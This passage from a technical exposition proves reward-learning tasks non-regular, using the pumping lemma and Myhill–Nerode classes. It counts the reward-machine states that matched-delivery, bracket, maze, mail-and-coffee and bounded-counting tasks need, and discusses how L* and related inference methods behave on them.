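The last class contains every finished episode and every history in which the agent has made an irreparable mistake. To distinguish the classes, a correct device must store whether the agent is still collecting, is delivering or can no longer earn the reward, and in the first two cases how many items are undelivered. It needs nothing else from the history. Once deliveries have begun, for example, histories with two undelivered items belong to the same class whether the agent collected three items or three hundred.

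The pumping proof gives no such list. It shows that every machine has a harmful loop among its responses to c, but not what memory would remove the problem. It is also longer because it must handle every split the claimant could make, while the class proof needs only an infinite set of histories and a continuation for each pair. According to Trinity College Dublin's notes, the right string for a pumping proof can be hard to guess, and their chapter on the pumping lemma describes the Myhill–Nerode theorem as "better in nearly all respects".

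Both proofs use the pigeonhole principle, and the class proof can also locate an error in a particular machine. If a machine has m states, then two of the m + 1 histories with zero to m collections, cⁱ and cʲ with i < j ≤ m, lead to the same state. The machine then outputs the same final reward on cⁱdʲf and cʲdʲf, although the task assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. In the eight-state machine that counts to three, c³ and c⁴ are the first histories to lead to the same state, so the traces to test are c³d⁴f and c⁴d⁴f. The machine outputs 0 on both and is wrong on c⁴d⁴f. The general pumping argument, with p = 8, used traces about twice as long.

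### A task that satisfies the pumping lemma

In the following task, the rewarded traces form a non-regular language that still has the pumping property. At the start of an episode, a bell rings zero or more times, and each ring produces the event b. If the bell rings exactly once, the agent earns 1 for a trace of the form bcⁿdⁿf with n ≥ 1. If it doesn't ring, or rings at least twice, the agent earns 1 for any string of c's and d's followed by f. Every other trace earns 0.

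Let B be the set of traces that earn 1. A claimant who says B is regular can win every round of the pumping game by announcing p = 2. Whichever trace of at least two events the refuter picks from B, the claimant can pump one of four loops and keep the trace in B.

| Rings at the start | Loop y | Rings after i copies of y | Why the trace still earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the first c or d | none | without a ring, any c's and d's will do |
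| one | b | i | i = 1 changes nothing, and any other i lifts the restriction |
| two | bb | 2i | 2i is never 1 |
| k ≥ 3 | b | k − 1 + i | at least two rings remain |

In the row without rings, a trace with at least two events has a c or d before its final f, so the loop exists. All four loops lie within the first two events, as p = 2 requires. B therefore satisfies every condition of the lemma.

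Yet B is not regular. For different positive i and j, the continuation dⁱf earns 1 after bcⁱ and 0 after bcʲ, so bc, bcc, bccc and so on all lie in different classes. Only traces with exactly one ring require counting, and for these the claimant can always choose the ring as the loop. Deleting or repeating the ring gives a trace that no longer requires counting, so the game never tests whether a machine remembers how many c's it has read.

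Pumping can still show that B is not regular if we first restrict B to a regular pattern. The traces in B that match bc\*d\*f form the set {bcⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}. The pumping proof for matched delivery carries over to this smaller set, because repeating a loop that contains the b now gives a trace outside the set. Hence neither the smaller set nor B is regular. This method requires finding a suitable pattern first. The Myhill–Nerode method doesn't need this step in principle, because every non-regular language has infinitely many classes, although finding a suitable list of histories can still take ingenuity.

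### Pumping conditions that are also sufficient

The ordinary pumping lemma cannot prove that the bell task is non-regular, because the claimant chooses where the loop goes. Stronger conditions restrict that choice. *Regular Languages* (Yu, 1997) describes four pumping lemmas, two of which give necessary conditions for regularity and two of which give conditions that are also sufficient.

One way to get a sufficient condition is to pump histories instead of complete traces, and to require that pumping never changes a history's class. Jaffe published a lemma of this kind in 1978. Suppose there is a number k such that every history of length k has a non-empty section whose deletion gives an equivalent history. Then any history with at least k events is equivalent to a shorter one, obtained by deleting such a section from its first k events. The whole history stays in its class because equivalent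 histories stay equivalent when the same events follow. Repeating the step gives an equivalent history with fewer than k events. There are only finitely many such histories, so there are finitely many classes.

In another approach, the refuter picks any trace, whether or not it is in the language, and marks out any m consecutive non-empty blocks within it. The claimant must then find one or more adjacent blocks that can be deleted without changing whether the trace is in the language. The claimant can always do this for a regular language if m is the number of states in an automaton for it, because the m blocks have m + 1 boundaries and the automaton must be in the same state at two of them.

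Ehrenfeucht, Parikh and Rozenberg (1981), in *Pumping Lemmas for Regular Sets*, proved the converse, that any language satisfying this block condition is regular. They left open whether the same holds if the claimant must repeat blocks instead of deleting them. Varricchio (1997), in *A pumping condition for regular sets*, proved that it does.

The bell task fails both block conditions, as it must. The refuter takes bcᵐdᵐf and makes each of the m c's a separate block, so the claimant cannot delete or repeat the ring. Deleting a run of k blocks gives bcᵐ⁻ᵏdᵐf and repeating it once gives bcᵐ⁺ᵏdᵐf, neither of which earns the reward.

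### What happens when an algorithm looks for the classes

Several methods infer a reward machine from an agent's experience, so a designer doesn't have to write it by hand. Many of them build on L\*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that in effect searches for Myhill–Nerode classes. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how L\* works. The learner can ask a teacher for the correct output on a particular string (a membership query), or propose a machine and ask whether it is correct on all strings (an equivalence query). If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample.

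The learner records the answers in a table like the one for matched delivery above, with histories as rows and continuations as columns. Before it proposes a machine, the table has to pass two tests:

- it is closed if adding one event to a listed history always gives a row that some listed history already has; if not, the learner lists the longer history too,
- it is consistent if histories with equal rows still have equal rows after the same event; if not, the learner adds a column that separates them.

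The proposed machine has one state for each distinct row. This is the class construction from the proof, but with a finite list of continuations instead of all possible ones. Two histories with different rows belong to different classes, because the continuation in at least one column distinguishes them. Two histories with equal rows may still belong to different classes, because a continuation that hasn't been tried could distinguish them.

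On the matched-delivery task, suppose the learner starts with the empty history and the columns c, d and f, and the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. No first or second event earns a reward, so all rows are zero and the learner proposes a one-state machine that always outputs 0. The teacher returns cdf, and the learner adds the histories c, cd and cdf. The rows for c and the empty history are equal so far, but appending d to each gives cd and d, which have different entries in column f (1 and 0). The learner resolves this inconsistency by adding the column df. It then adds the column cdf to resolve a similar conflict between the empty history and cdf. The table now has four distinct rows, and the resulting machine rewards only cdf.

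The next counterexample, ccddf, leads to six states, and cccdddf leads to eight. The eight-state machine differs from the one that counts to three only in its response to a fourth collection, after which it never gives a reward. In general, the machine proposed after cᵏdᵏf has 2k + 2 states and fails on every matched trace with more than k collections. Every proposed machine is finite and therefore wrong, so a truthful teacher always has another counterexample. Each counterexample forces new states, so the algorithm never finishes. The same happens on the bell task, where the number of rows after a single ring keeps growing.

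Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, use L\* to learn reward machines in a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities the agent already knows. Their upper limit on the number of queries is of order |I|² + |I|mn², where |I| is the number of possible events, m the length of the longest counterexample and n the number of states in the smallest correct machine. The limit does not apply to matched delivery, which has no finite n. Their own example is a treasure hunt in which an agent obtains a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it, for rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. A finite machine can record the stage of the hunt, however many times the agent repeats parts of it, so the limit applies.

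Their method has no teacher to confirm that the machine is correct. The agent acts on its current machine until a reward differs from the machine's prediction. If the expected reward under that machine is below a value set by a domain expert, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. On matched delivery, such a learner could settle on a wrong machine. With the four-state machine, the agent would collect one item, deliver it and finish every time, so its rewards would always match the machine's predictions.

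Random exploration would find further counterexamples, but more and more slowly. As a simple model, suppose each event is c, d or f with probability 1/3, and f ends the episode. The trace cⁿdⁿf then has probability 1/3²ⁿ⁺¹, and the sum of these probabilities over all n above k is the share of episodes that contradict the current machine.

| Last counterexample | States in the machine | Episodes that contradict the machine |
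|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 in 24 |
| cdf | 4 | 1 in 216 |
| ccddf | 6 | 1 in 1,944 |
| cccdddf | 8 | 1 in 17,496 |

Each further item makes contradictions nine times rarer, so a long run without one is weak evidence that the machine is correct. Hsiung and colleagues also consider equivalence queries that only sample strings, and they prove that their learner then finds, with high probability, a machine with a small error rate on the sampled distribution. Their proof assumes that some finite machine is correct. In the model above, an eight-state machine already has a very small error rate, but it still fails to give the reward whenever an agent collects four or more items and delivers them all. An agent that seeks out larger deliveries would encounter these errors far more often than they occur in the sampled strings.

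Other methods fix the number of states in advance. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a machine from an agent's behaviour, without access to rewards or event labels. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A solver then searches for a machine that satisfies all these constraints. The method needs an upper bound u on the number of machine states. They prove that histories longer than |S|u² steps add no new constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states. With 20 environment states and u = 4, this limit is 320 steps.

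The guarantee again assumes that a machine within the bound produced the behaviour. An agent that performs matched delivery correctly for every n violates this assumption. After i collections and i deliveries it finishes, but after more than i collections and i deliveries it keeps delivering. Different numbers of collections must therefore lead to different machine states, since otherwise the same i deliveries would lead from both to the same state. Once the data cover u + 1 such numbers, no machine with u states fits them, so the solver finds no solution. A larger bound allows a solution for the same data, but histories with more collections can rule out that bound too.

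## Balanced fetch-and-return tasks

In matched delivery, the agent makes all its collections before any deliveries. Other tasks let it alternate between the two, or depend on which items it returns as well as how many. The five tasks in this section are all non-regular, so no finite-state reward machine specifies any of them, but they differ widely in how much memory a correct device needs. As in the class theorem, we assume that every string of events can occur.

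### How fast the classes accumulate

Each of these tasks has infinitely many Myhill–Nerode classes, so they cannot be ranked by the total. The number of classes among histories of at most N events is more useful. Fijalkow (2019) uses this count in *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages*, apart from a small difference in how he treats the empty continuation. He allows automata with infinitely many states and shows that a deterministic one must be able to reach at least this many states within N events.

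Matched delivery has 2N + 1 classes: one for the empty history, N for the collecting stage, N − 1 for the delivering stage and one for everything else.

Fijalkow credits Karp with the result that the count grows at least linearly for every non-regular language. If every history of N + 1 events falls into a class that shorter histories have already reached, then so does every history of N + 2 events. This is because its first N + 1 events can be replaced with an equivalent history of at most N events, which leaves at most N + 1 events in total. The same argument applies to every greater length, so no new class ever appears. A task with infinitely many classes must therefore gain at least one at every length, which gives at least N + 1 classes within N events. The count also cannot exceed the number of histories, which grows exponentially.

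### Fetching and returning in any order

The symbol c stands for fetching an item and d for returning one. In the first task, the agent may fetch and return items in any order, as long as it has never returned more items than it has fetched and its bag is empty when it finishes.

The rewarded traces have the form wf, where w is a string of c's and d's with equally many of each, and every prefix of w has at least as many c's as d's. If we read c as an opening bracket and d as a closing one, w is a string of correctly matched brackets, called a Dyck word. The string w may be empty, so an agent that finishes immediately also earns the reward.

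The table compares this task with matched delivery and with the second task, which drops the rule about running short.

| Trace | Matched delivery | Balanced | Equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ccddf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cdcdf | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ccdcddf | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cddcf | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dcf | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ccdf | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced language is not regular. Its traces that match the regular pattern cc\*dd\*f are exactly the traces cⁿdⁿf with n ≥ 1, which make up the matched-delivery language. Intersection with a regular pattern preserves regularity, so if the balanced language were regular, the matched-delivery language would be too, and it is not. A direct pumping proof also works, but not with the trace (cd)ᵖf. For p ≥ 2, y can be cd, and repeating it only adds one-item trips, which leave the trace balanced.

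Two histories that leave i and j items in the bag, with i ≠ j, belong to different classes. The continuation dⁱf earns 1 after the first history and 0 after the second, where the agent either runs out of items or finishes with some left over. Histories that have obeyed the rules and leave the same number of items in the bag are equivalent, because the future depends only on that number. Within N events the bag can hold from 0 to N items, and one more class covers finished episodes and mistakes, so there are N + 2 classes.

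This is about half the figure for matched delivery, although far more traces earn the reward. For n fetches and n returns, the number of balanced orders is the Catalan number, (2n)!/(n!(n + 1)!), as *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity* (2020) recalls. With ten fetches there are 16,796 orders, whereas matched delivery allows one. But a device for matched delivery must also remember whether deliveries have begun, and for the balanced task this makes no difference. (A fixed limit on what the bag can hold would make the language regular.)

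### Equal totals, with no rule about running short

Suppose the agent starts with a supply of items, so it can return some before fetching any and replace them later. The reward is 1 on f whenever the numbers of c's and d's are equal, regardless of their order.

The traces in this language that match the pattern cc\*dd\*f are again exactly the matched-delivery traces, so this language is not regular either. In *Automata, languages, and grammars*, Moore (2019) proves this using equivalence classes, much as for matched delivery, and also draws the smallest automaton that recognises the language. Its states form a line that is infinite in both directions, with one letter moving a step to the right and the other a step to the left.

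The device has to track the number of fetches minus the number of returns. Within N events this difference can take any value from −N to N, and finished episodes form one more class, so there are 2N + 2 classes. Dropping the rule that returns can never outnumber fetches nearly doubles the number of classes. Under that rule, every history that went below zero was a failure, so all such histories could share a single class. Without the rule, the agent can still make up a shortfall, so the device has to store its size.

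With three kinds of event, as when the agent must fetch, clean and return equally many items in any order, the growth in the number of states becomes quadratic. Fijalkow describes an automaton for this language that stores two differences, fetches minus cleans and fetches minus returns. Each lies between −N and N, so he bounds the number of reachable states by (2N + 1)². Many of those pairs are unreachable because a single event cannot change the two differences independently. An exact count gives (3N² + 3N + 2)/2 pairs, which is 166 for N = 10, compared with his bound of 441. Both figures grow quadratically, so the looser bound is enough for his argument.

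### Two kinds of item, returned in reverse order

In the third task, the agent handles two kinds of item, such as trays and boxes. The symbols c₁ and d₁ stand for fetching and returning a tray, and c₂ and d₂ for fetching and returning a box. The agent must always return the item it fetched most recently among those it still holds, and it must hold nothing at the end. So c₁c₂d₂d₁f earns the reward, while c₁c₂d₁d₂f earns nothing, even though it also has equal numbers of fetches and returns for each kind of item.

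If trays are round brackets and boxes are square ones, the brackets must nest, so [()] is allowed and [(]) is not. *Exploring the Topological Entropy of Formal Languages* (2018) defines a string as correctly nested if repeatedly deleting adjacent matching pairs leaves the empty string. For example, c₁c₂d₂d₁ becomes c₁d₁ and then the empty string, but c₁c₂d₁d₂ has no adjacent matching pair to delete.

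This task also reduces to matched delivery. The pattern c₁c₁\*d₁d₁\*f selects the rewarded traces in which the agent fetches one or more trays, then returns them all, and never touches a box. These are the matched-delivery traces with subscripts added, so the language is not regular.

This proof badly understates the memory needed, because it discards every trace that contains a box. Suppose an automaton with s states accepted the right traces up to some length. The pattern needs five states of its own, so the intersection would give an automaton for matched delivery with at most 5s states. Matched delivery requires only linearly many states, so this argument does not rule out linear growth in s.

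Using a different continuation for each sequence of fetches gives the exact number of classes. Let g be a history that consists only of fetches, such as c₁c₂c₂. The continuation that returns those items in reverse order and finishes, here d₂d₂d₁f, earns 1 after g. It earns 0 after any other sequence of fetches, because the agent returns the wrong kind of item, runs out, or finishes with items in hand. Different sequences of fetches are therefore in different classes. There are 2ᵏ sequences of k fetches, so sequences of 0 to N fetches give 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 classes. Every other history that can still earn the reward is equivalent to the sequence of fetches for the items the agent still holds. Finished episodes and mistakes form one more class, which makes the total exactly 2ᴺ⁺¹.

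The required order of return causes this growth. Suppose the agent may return items in any order, but must still return everything and never return more of either kind than it holds. A device then needs to track only how many trays and how many boxes the agent holds. These two numbers can form (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 pairs within N events. For N = 10, this gives 67 classes, including one for failures and finished episodes, compared with 2,048 when order matters.

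*Topological Entropy of Formal Languages* (2015) makes the same comparison with a related measure. It counts the classes that continuations of at most n letters can separate, and defines entropy as the exponential rate at which that count grows with n. The entropy is zero for one type of bracket and positive for several types, but it is also zero for several types if each opening bracket only has to be closed at some point. The 2015 paper left the exact value for several types open, and *Exploring the Topological Entropy of Formal Languages* found it to be the base-2 logarithm of the number of types, which is 1 for trays and boxes. The measure separates exponential growth from slower growth, but it does not distinguish the one-bracket language from a regular one, because regular languages also have entropy zero.

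### Retracing a path through a maze

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* uses a search task as its main example. An agent walks through a grid maze from a starting point to a treasure, then has to go back along the path it came by. The letters u, d, l and r stand for moves up, down, left and right (so d no longer means a return), t marks the treasure and x the starting point. The paper defines the task with a grammar:

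- S → P x
- P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

A derivation begins with S and replaces one capital letter at a time with one of the alternatives to the right of its arrow, until only small letters remain. For example, S becomes Px, then uPdx, then urPldx and finally urtldx, which means the agent goes up and right to the treasure, then left and down to the start. Each replacement of P except the last adds a move out and the opposite move back, so the return is always the outward path reversed. Such a grammar is called context-free because every rule replaces a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it.

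The grammar writes t and x as separate letters, while the paper's labelling function attaches each to the move that reaches its location, so the same walk yields the four events {u}, {r, t}, {l} and {d, x}. The paper's machine also gives a reward of −1 for a wrong move on the way back. Neither difference makes the language regular, and the counts below treat t and x as separate letters, as the grammar does.

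Intersecting this task's language with the pattern uu\*tdd\*x leaves {uⁿtdⁿx : n ≥ 1}, the traces in which the agent walks straight up and then straight back down. This is the matched-delivery language with different letters and a t in the middle. The task doesn't quite reduce to matched delivery, because intersection only discards whole traces and so can't remove the t. The earlier proof still works with a small change, using the continuation tdⁱx to separate uⁱ from uʲ.

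As with the trays and boxes, that step leaves out most of what the device must remember. For any outward path w, the continuation consisting of t, the reversed path back and x earns 1 after w and 0 after every other outward path, so the 4ᵏ paths of length k are all inequivalent. After the treasure, the device needs to remember only the rest of the way back. Within N events there are (5·4ᴺ + 1)/3 classes, counting the outward paths of up to N moves, the remaining return paths of up to N − 1 moves and one class for all failures.

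The paper proves its own exponential bound on a simpler language, the marked palindromes σxσᴿ, where σ is any string of zeros and ones, x is now just a marker, and σᴿ is σ written backwards. The continuation xσᴿ earns the reward after σ and after no other string, so the 2ᵏ strings of length k are all inequivalent. The paper takes this argument from Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg (1968) and applies it to machines with counters, which need at least 2ᵏ different combinations of state and counter values after reading k symbols. The same bound applies to any deterministic device that recognises the language, whatever form its memory takes.

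A rule forbidding the agent to repeat itself would be just as demanding. Fijalkow considers pairs of binary strings, separated by a marker, in which the second string must differ from the first. A deterministic automaton has to be in a different state after each possible first string, because each one requires it to reject a different second string.

Returning to the start by any route takes much less memory. If the labels record only moves, the device must check that ups equal downs and lefts equal rights, which Moore sets as an exercise. It only needs to track the agent's displacement, which can take 2N² + 2N + 1 values within N moves, or 221 for N = 10. With the label x, it doesn't need to track displacement either. A reward machine with three states can reward an agent that finds the treasure and later arrives at x, because the label marks the arrival.

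### One coffee for each item of mail

The last of the five tasks comes from the office world of Bester and colleagues. At the start of each episode, the environment generates a random amount of mail. The agent must collect all of it, make one coffee for each employee who has mail, and then deliver the mail and coffee to them. It fails at once if it makes or delivers the wrong number of coffees or walks into a decoration.

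The paper describes the task in words, but it can be written as a trace language in which m stands for picking up one item of mail, k for making one coffee, g for giving one person their mail and coffee, and f for finishing. With one item of mail per person, and leaving out the decorations, the rewarded traces are mⁿkⁿgⁿf for n ≥ 1. This version checks the counts at f, whereas the paper's agent would fail earlier, and it assumes the m's in the trace account for all the mail.

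The class argument shows that this language is not regular. The continuation kⁱgⁱf earns 1 after mⁱ and 0 after mʲ for every j ≠ i, so m, mm, mmm and so on all lie in different classes. Intersection cannot produce the matched-delivery language here, even after renaming the letters, because it only selects from the rewarded traces, and each of those contains three equal runs.

Another way to prove the language non-regular is to delete every g, which leaves {mⁿkⁿf : n ≥ 1}, a renamed copy of matched delivery. Deleting a letter preserves regularity, because replacing each transition on g in an automaton for the original language with one that reads nothing gives an automaton for the new language. The new automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning it has several possible moves at once, but Moore shows how to convert it into a deterministic one whose states are sets of the old states. The conversion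 can turn s states into as many as 2ˢ. This growth doesn't affect the proof, but it makes deletion even less useful than intersection for estimating how much memory the task needs.

The classes show why a device for this task must keep two numbers during the coffee stage, whereas a single difference was enough for matched delivery. After mⁿkʲ, with j < n, the only rewarded continuation is kⁿ⁻ʲgⁿf, so the agent must still fetch n − j coffees and then make n deliveries. The histories mmk and mmmkk both require one more coffee, but the first then requires two deliveries and the second three. Bester and colleagues therefore use two counters.

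Once the coffees are complete, only the number of remaining deliveries matters. For example, mmkk and mmmkkkg belong to the same class because both need ggf to finish. For N ≥ 3, there are ⌊N²/4⌋ + N + 3 classes within N events.

| Task | Classes within N events | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, any order | N + 2 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Matched delivery | 2N + 1 | 11 | 21 | 41 |
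| Equal totals | 2N + 2 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
| Mail and coffee | ⌊N²/4⌋ + N + 3 | 14 | 38 | 123 |
| Two kinds, reverse order | 2ᴺ⁺¹ | 64 | 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| Maze | (5·4ᴺ + 1)/3 | 1,707 | 1,747,627 | about 1.8 trillion |

Counting classes ranks these tasks differently from the usual method in language theory, which sorts languages by the kind of grammar they need. The maze language is context-free. The mail-and-coffee language is not, since no context-free grammar can keep three runs equal, and Bester and colleagues place it among the context-sensitive languages, the next class up. The mail-and-coffee task is therefore harder by the grammar ranking, but after 20 events it has 123 classes, while the maze has more than a trillion. The rankings differ because the kind of grammar reflects how a device must organise its memory, while the class count measures how much it must remember. The mail-and-coffee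 task requires remembering a pair of numbers, which is awkward with a single stack.

### Events that carry numbers

In all the tasks so far, representing a large number takes a long trace. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, a single event can carry the number, because an event is a set of named values, such as the action "move", the direction "north" and the distance 3. One of the paper's examples requires a move north by some distance y to be followed by a move south by the same distance. After a move of y in any other direction, the example requires a move north by y, which works as a return if south is the only other direction.

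If north(y) and south(y) denote these events and the reward is 1 on completing the pair, the rewarded traces are north(y)south(y) and south(y)north(y) for every whole number y ≥ 1. The pumping lemma cannot show that this set of traces is non-regular, because it constrains only traces of at least p events. Every rewarded trace has two events, so the lemma holds trivially with p = 3.

This alphabet is infinite because it contains a separate event for every distance. A reward machine as defined earlier has a finite alphabet, so it cannot read these events. If the alphabet were finite, the language would be regular, because there would be only finitely many traces of two events and every finite language is regular.

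A machine with finitely many states cannot specify this task even if it reads an infinite alphabet, with a transition for each of the infinitely many events. The continuation south(y) earns 1 after north(y) and 0 after north(z) for any z ≠ y, so each distance has its own class. Inequivalent histories must lead to different states whatever the size of the alphabet, so no finite number of states is enough. All these classes appear after a single event, so the number of classes within N events is infinite for every N ≥ 1 and is no longer a useful measure.

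If distances have a maximum D, there are 2D + 2 classes: one for the start, one for each combination of direction and distance, and one for everything finished or failed. According to the paper, a reward machine likewise needs a state for each combination of direction and y, and it cannot process a distance outside the range its designer chose.

A task can also require the agent to repeat an event as many times as a number it read earlier. In the paper's numerical experiment, the agent reads a number n from the square marked A, then visits B, then C, and then D exactly n times. If n had no upper limit, the pumping argument would work again, even over the infinite alphabet, because the lemma's proof counts only states. The refuter offers A(p)BCDᵖ. Repeating any loop the claimant can choose breaks the task, because the loop either contains A, B or C, which may occur only once, or consists of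 D's, which must occur exactly p times.

Spelling the distance out also avoids the infinite alphabet. With one event per unit of distance, "north by y, then south by y" becomes a run of y steps north and a run of y steps south, which is the pattern of matched delivery. With binary digits, north(5)south(5) becomes north 101 south 101, and the device must check that the second string of digits repeats the first. Without the two direction words, this is the language of strings written twice in a row, which Moore gives as an exercise in proving languages non-regular. Digits make the traces much shorter, since a distance of 1,000 takes ten digits instead of a thousand steps, but the device still has to distinguish every distance from every other, and it has to do so after fewer events. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ distances with k digits, and the device needs a different state for each of them after reading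 those digits.

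## Counting that stays regular

Reward machines can specify some tasks that involve counting visits, although Toro Icarte and colleagues place such counting beyond them. No finite machine can give a reward of n on the nth visit to a state, or check that two unlimited counts are equal. But three states are enough to reward every third visit, and eleven are enough to reward only the tenth. Bester and colleagues repeat the claim in a stronger form, writing that methods based on finite machines cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits. Their own appendix contains a counterexample, a reward machine for the mail-and-coffee task with N = 10.

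### Rewards that depend on one count

Suppose the event v marks a visit to some state, and the reward for the nth visit is g(n). All other steps earn 0 and leave the machine's state unchanged. A simple test determines which functions g a reward machine can output.

A machine that reads v over and over eventually repeats a state, and from then on it cycles through the same rewards in the same order. So g must eventually repeat too, which means there are numbers a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1 such that g(n + b) = g(n) for every n > a. Here a is the length of any irregular start and b is the period.

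A finite-state reward machine can specify any function of this kind. Its states are w₀, w₁, …, wₐ₊ᵦ₋₁, where the last subscript is a + b − 1. In state wᵢ the agent has made i visits, or a number that is equivalent to i for all later rewards. On v the machine outputs g(i + 1) and moves to the next state in the list, except that the last state leads back to wₐ. If a and b are as small as possible, no machine has fewer than a + b states, because each of these states leads to a different sequence of rewards.

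| Reward for the nth visit | a | b | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the third visit only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 on the third visit and all later ones | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 on every third visit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 on every third visit after the tenth | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | none | none | no machine |
| n on the nth visit | none | none | no machine |

No finite-state reward machine can specify the tasks in the last two rows, for different reasons. Rewarding the square numbers takes only two reward values, but the gaps between rewards keep growing, so the pattern never repeats. Giving n points takes infinitely many reward values.

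The machine that rewards every third visit has states w₀, w₁ and w₂, one for each remainder when the number of visits is divided by three. The event v moves it from w₀ to w₁ and from w₁ to w₂ with reward 0, then from w₂ back to w₀ with reward 1. The machine doesn't store the total number of visits, so it is in the same state after three visits as after three million.

These counts assume that the reward is attached to each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that such a machine sometimes needs fewer states than one with a fixed reward for each state, and this task is an example. If the reward depended only on the state entered, the third visit would have to lead to a state that outputs 1. If the next step is not a visit, the output must be 0, so the machine would need a fourth state to move to.

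When a task depends on several counts, the machine may have to store them all at once, and the numbers of states multiply. Suppose the agent must collect at least M items of each of q kinds, in any order, before it finishes. The machine can stop counting each kind at M, which leaves (M + 1)^q combinations, plus one state for finished episodes. With ten kinds and M = 1 that is 1,025 states, and with M = 3 it is 1,048,577. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as a difficulty for reward machines whenever subtasks have no fixed order. The task is still regular, but the machine may be too large to use.

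### A threshold that decides what comes next

A threshold can also determine which event the agent must produce later. In a task from *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, the agent sees the letter A some number N of times, with no upper limit, and then sees B. If N is less than a fixed number M, it must go to C next, and otherwise to D. The rewarded traces are therefore AᴺBC for N < M and AᴺBD for N ≥ M.

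The machine counts A's until it reaches M and then stays where it is. For M = 3, with at least one A required, it has seven states.

| State | on A | on B | on C | on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, no A yet | a₁ | t | t | t |
| a₁, one A | a₂ | low | t | t |
| a₂, two A's | a₃ | low | t | t |
| a₃, three or more | a₃ | high | t | t |
| low, C is due | t | t | t, reward 1 | t |
| high, D is due | t | t | t | t, reward 1 |
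| t, finished or failed | t | t | t | t |

For any M ≥ 2, the same design has M + 4 states, and none of them is redundant. A history with i A's, where i < M, can be separated from one with more A's by continuing both with M − 1 − i further A's, then B and C. The first history then has M − 1 A's and earns the reward, while the second has at least M and earns nothing.

The loop on a₃ discards the exact number of collections, but the machine doesn't need it because every N ≥ M requires the same continuation, BD. A similar loop made the machine for matched delivery fail. That machine was in u₃ after either three or four collections, although the two required different numbers of deliveries.

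In the paper, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli measure the size of a specification by its branches, meaning the states or counters that stand for different values of N. They find that a reward machine needs M branches, one for each value from 1 to M − 1 and one for all values from M upwards. Both this count and the M + 4 above grow linearly with the threshold M and do not increase with trace length.

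### Matched delivery with a limit on n

Suppose the designer limits matched delivery to at most N items, so the task rewards cⁿdⁿf only for 1 ≤ n ≤ N. A trace with more than N collections earns 0. The limit might come from the task or from a feature of the environment, such as a maximum episode length.

The histories fall into these classes:

- the empty history,
- cⁱ, one class for each i from 1 to N,
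- histories in which deliveries have begun and k remain, one class for each k from 0 to N − 1,
- finished episodes and histories with an irreparable mistake, all in one class.

The first three lines give 1 + N + N = 2N + 1 live classes, from which the agent can still earn the reward. The last adds a sink, a state that the machine never leaves. The smallest machine therefore has 2N + 2 states, or 22 for N = 10. (The earlier figure of 2N + 1 classes within N events counted histories by length, and N was not a limit on items.)

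In the machine below, uᵢ means i collections and vₖ means k deliveries still to make.

| State | on c | on d | on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | u₁ | t | t |
| uᵢ, for 1 ≤ i < N | uᵢ₊₁ | vᵢ₋₁ | t |
| u_N | t | v_N₋₁ | t |
| vₖ, for k ≥ 1 | t | vₖ₋₁ | t |
| v₀ | t | t | t, reward 1 |
| t | t | t | t |

For N = 3, this is the machine the L\* learner proposed after its third counterexample. It was wrong for the unlimited task but is correct for this one.

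No smaller machine works if every pair of classes has a distinguishing continuation. The continuation dⁱf earns 1 after cⁱ and 0 after any other number of collections. It also earns 0 after a history with k deliveries left, unless k = i. When k = i, i is below N, so the agent could still collect another item after cⁱ, and cdⁱ⁺¹f separates cⁱ from that history. The continuation cdf earns 1 only after the empty history, and dᵏf separates the delivery classes from each other. Finally, every live class has a continuation that earns 1, and the sink has none.

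No rewarded trace here is long enough for the pumping lemma to apply. The claimant announces p = 2N + 2, and the refuter must answer with a rewarded trace of at least that length. The longest one, cᴺdᴺf, has 2N + 1 events, so the refuter has no legal move. While reading that trace, the machine passes through each of its 2N + 2 states exactly once, so it never loops. The claimant would lose with any smaller p, because the refuter could then choose cᴺdᴺf, and repeating any part of it often enough produces a trace longer than every rewarded one.

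A machine for n = N alone also needs 2N + 2 states, one for each of the 2N + 1 positions before the final event and one for everything else. Accepting all smaller values of n as well changes some transitions but adds no states.

This matters for the experiment on AᴺBCDᴺ, where Bester and colleagues' counting automaton needed one policy but their reward-machine baselines needed one for each N. If N is at most M, a single reward machine with 3M + 2 states covers every value: M + 1 states while the agent observes A's, M after B, M for the D's still to come, and a sink. Part of their reported advantage in training samples may therefore come from comparing one policy with several.

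### Two counts with the same limit

In the mail-and-coffee task, the rewarded traces have the form mⁿkⁿgⁿf, where m stands for mail, k for coffee and g for a delivery. During the coffee stage, a reward machine has to track both the amount of mail and the number of coffees so far, so if n is at most N, the number of states it needs grows quadratically with N.

The machine's states and moves are:

- aᵢ, for i from 0 to N, means that the agent has i items of mail. On m it moves to aᵢ₊₁ if i < N. On k it moves to b(i − 1, i) if i ≥ 1.
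- b(r, n), for 0 ≤ r < n ≤ N, means that the agent must make r more coffees and then n deliveries. On k it moves to b(r − 1, n) if r ≥ 1. If r = 0, then on g it moves to b(0, n − 1), or to z if n = 1.
- z means that only f remains. On f it outputs 1 and moves to the sink.
- Every other event leads to the sink with reward 0.

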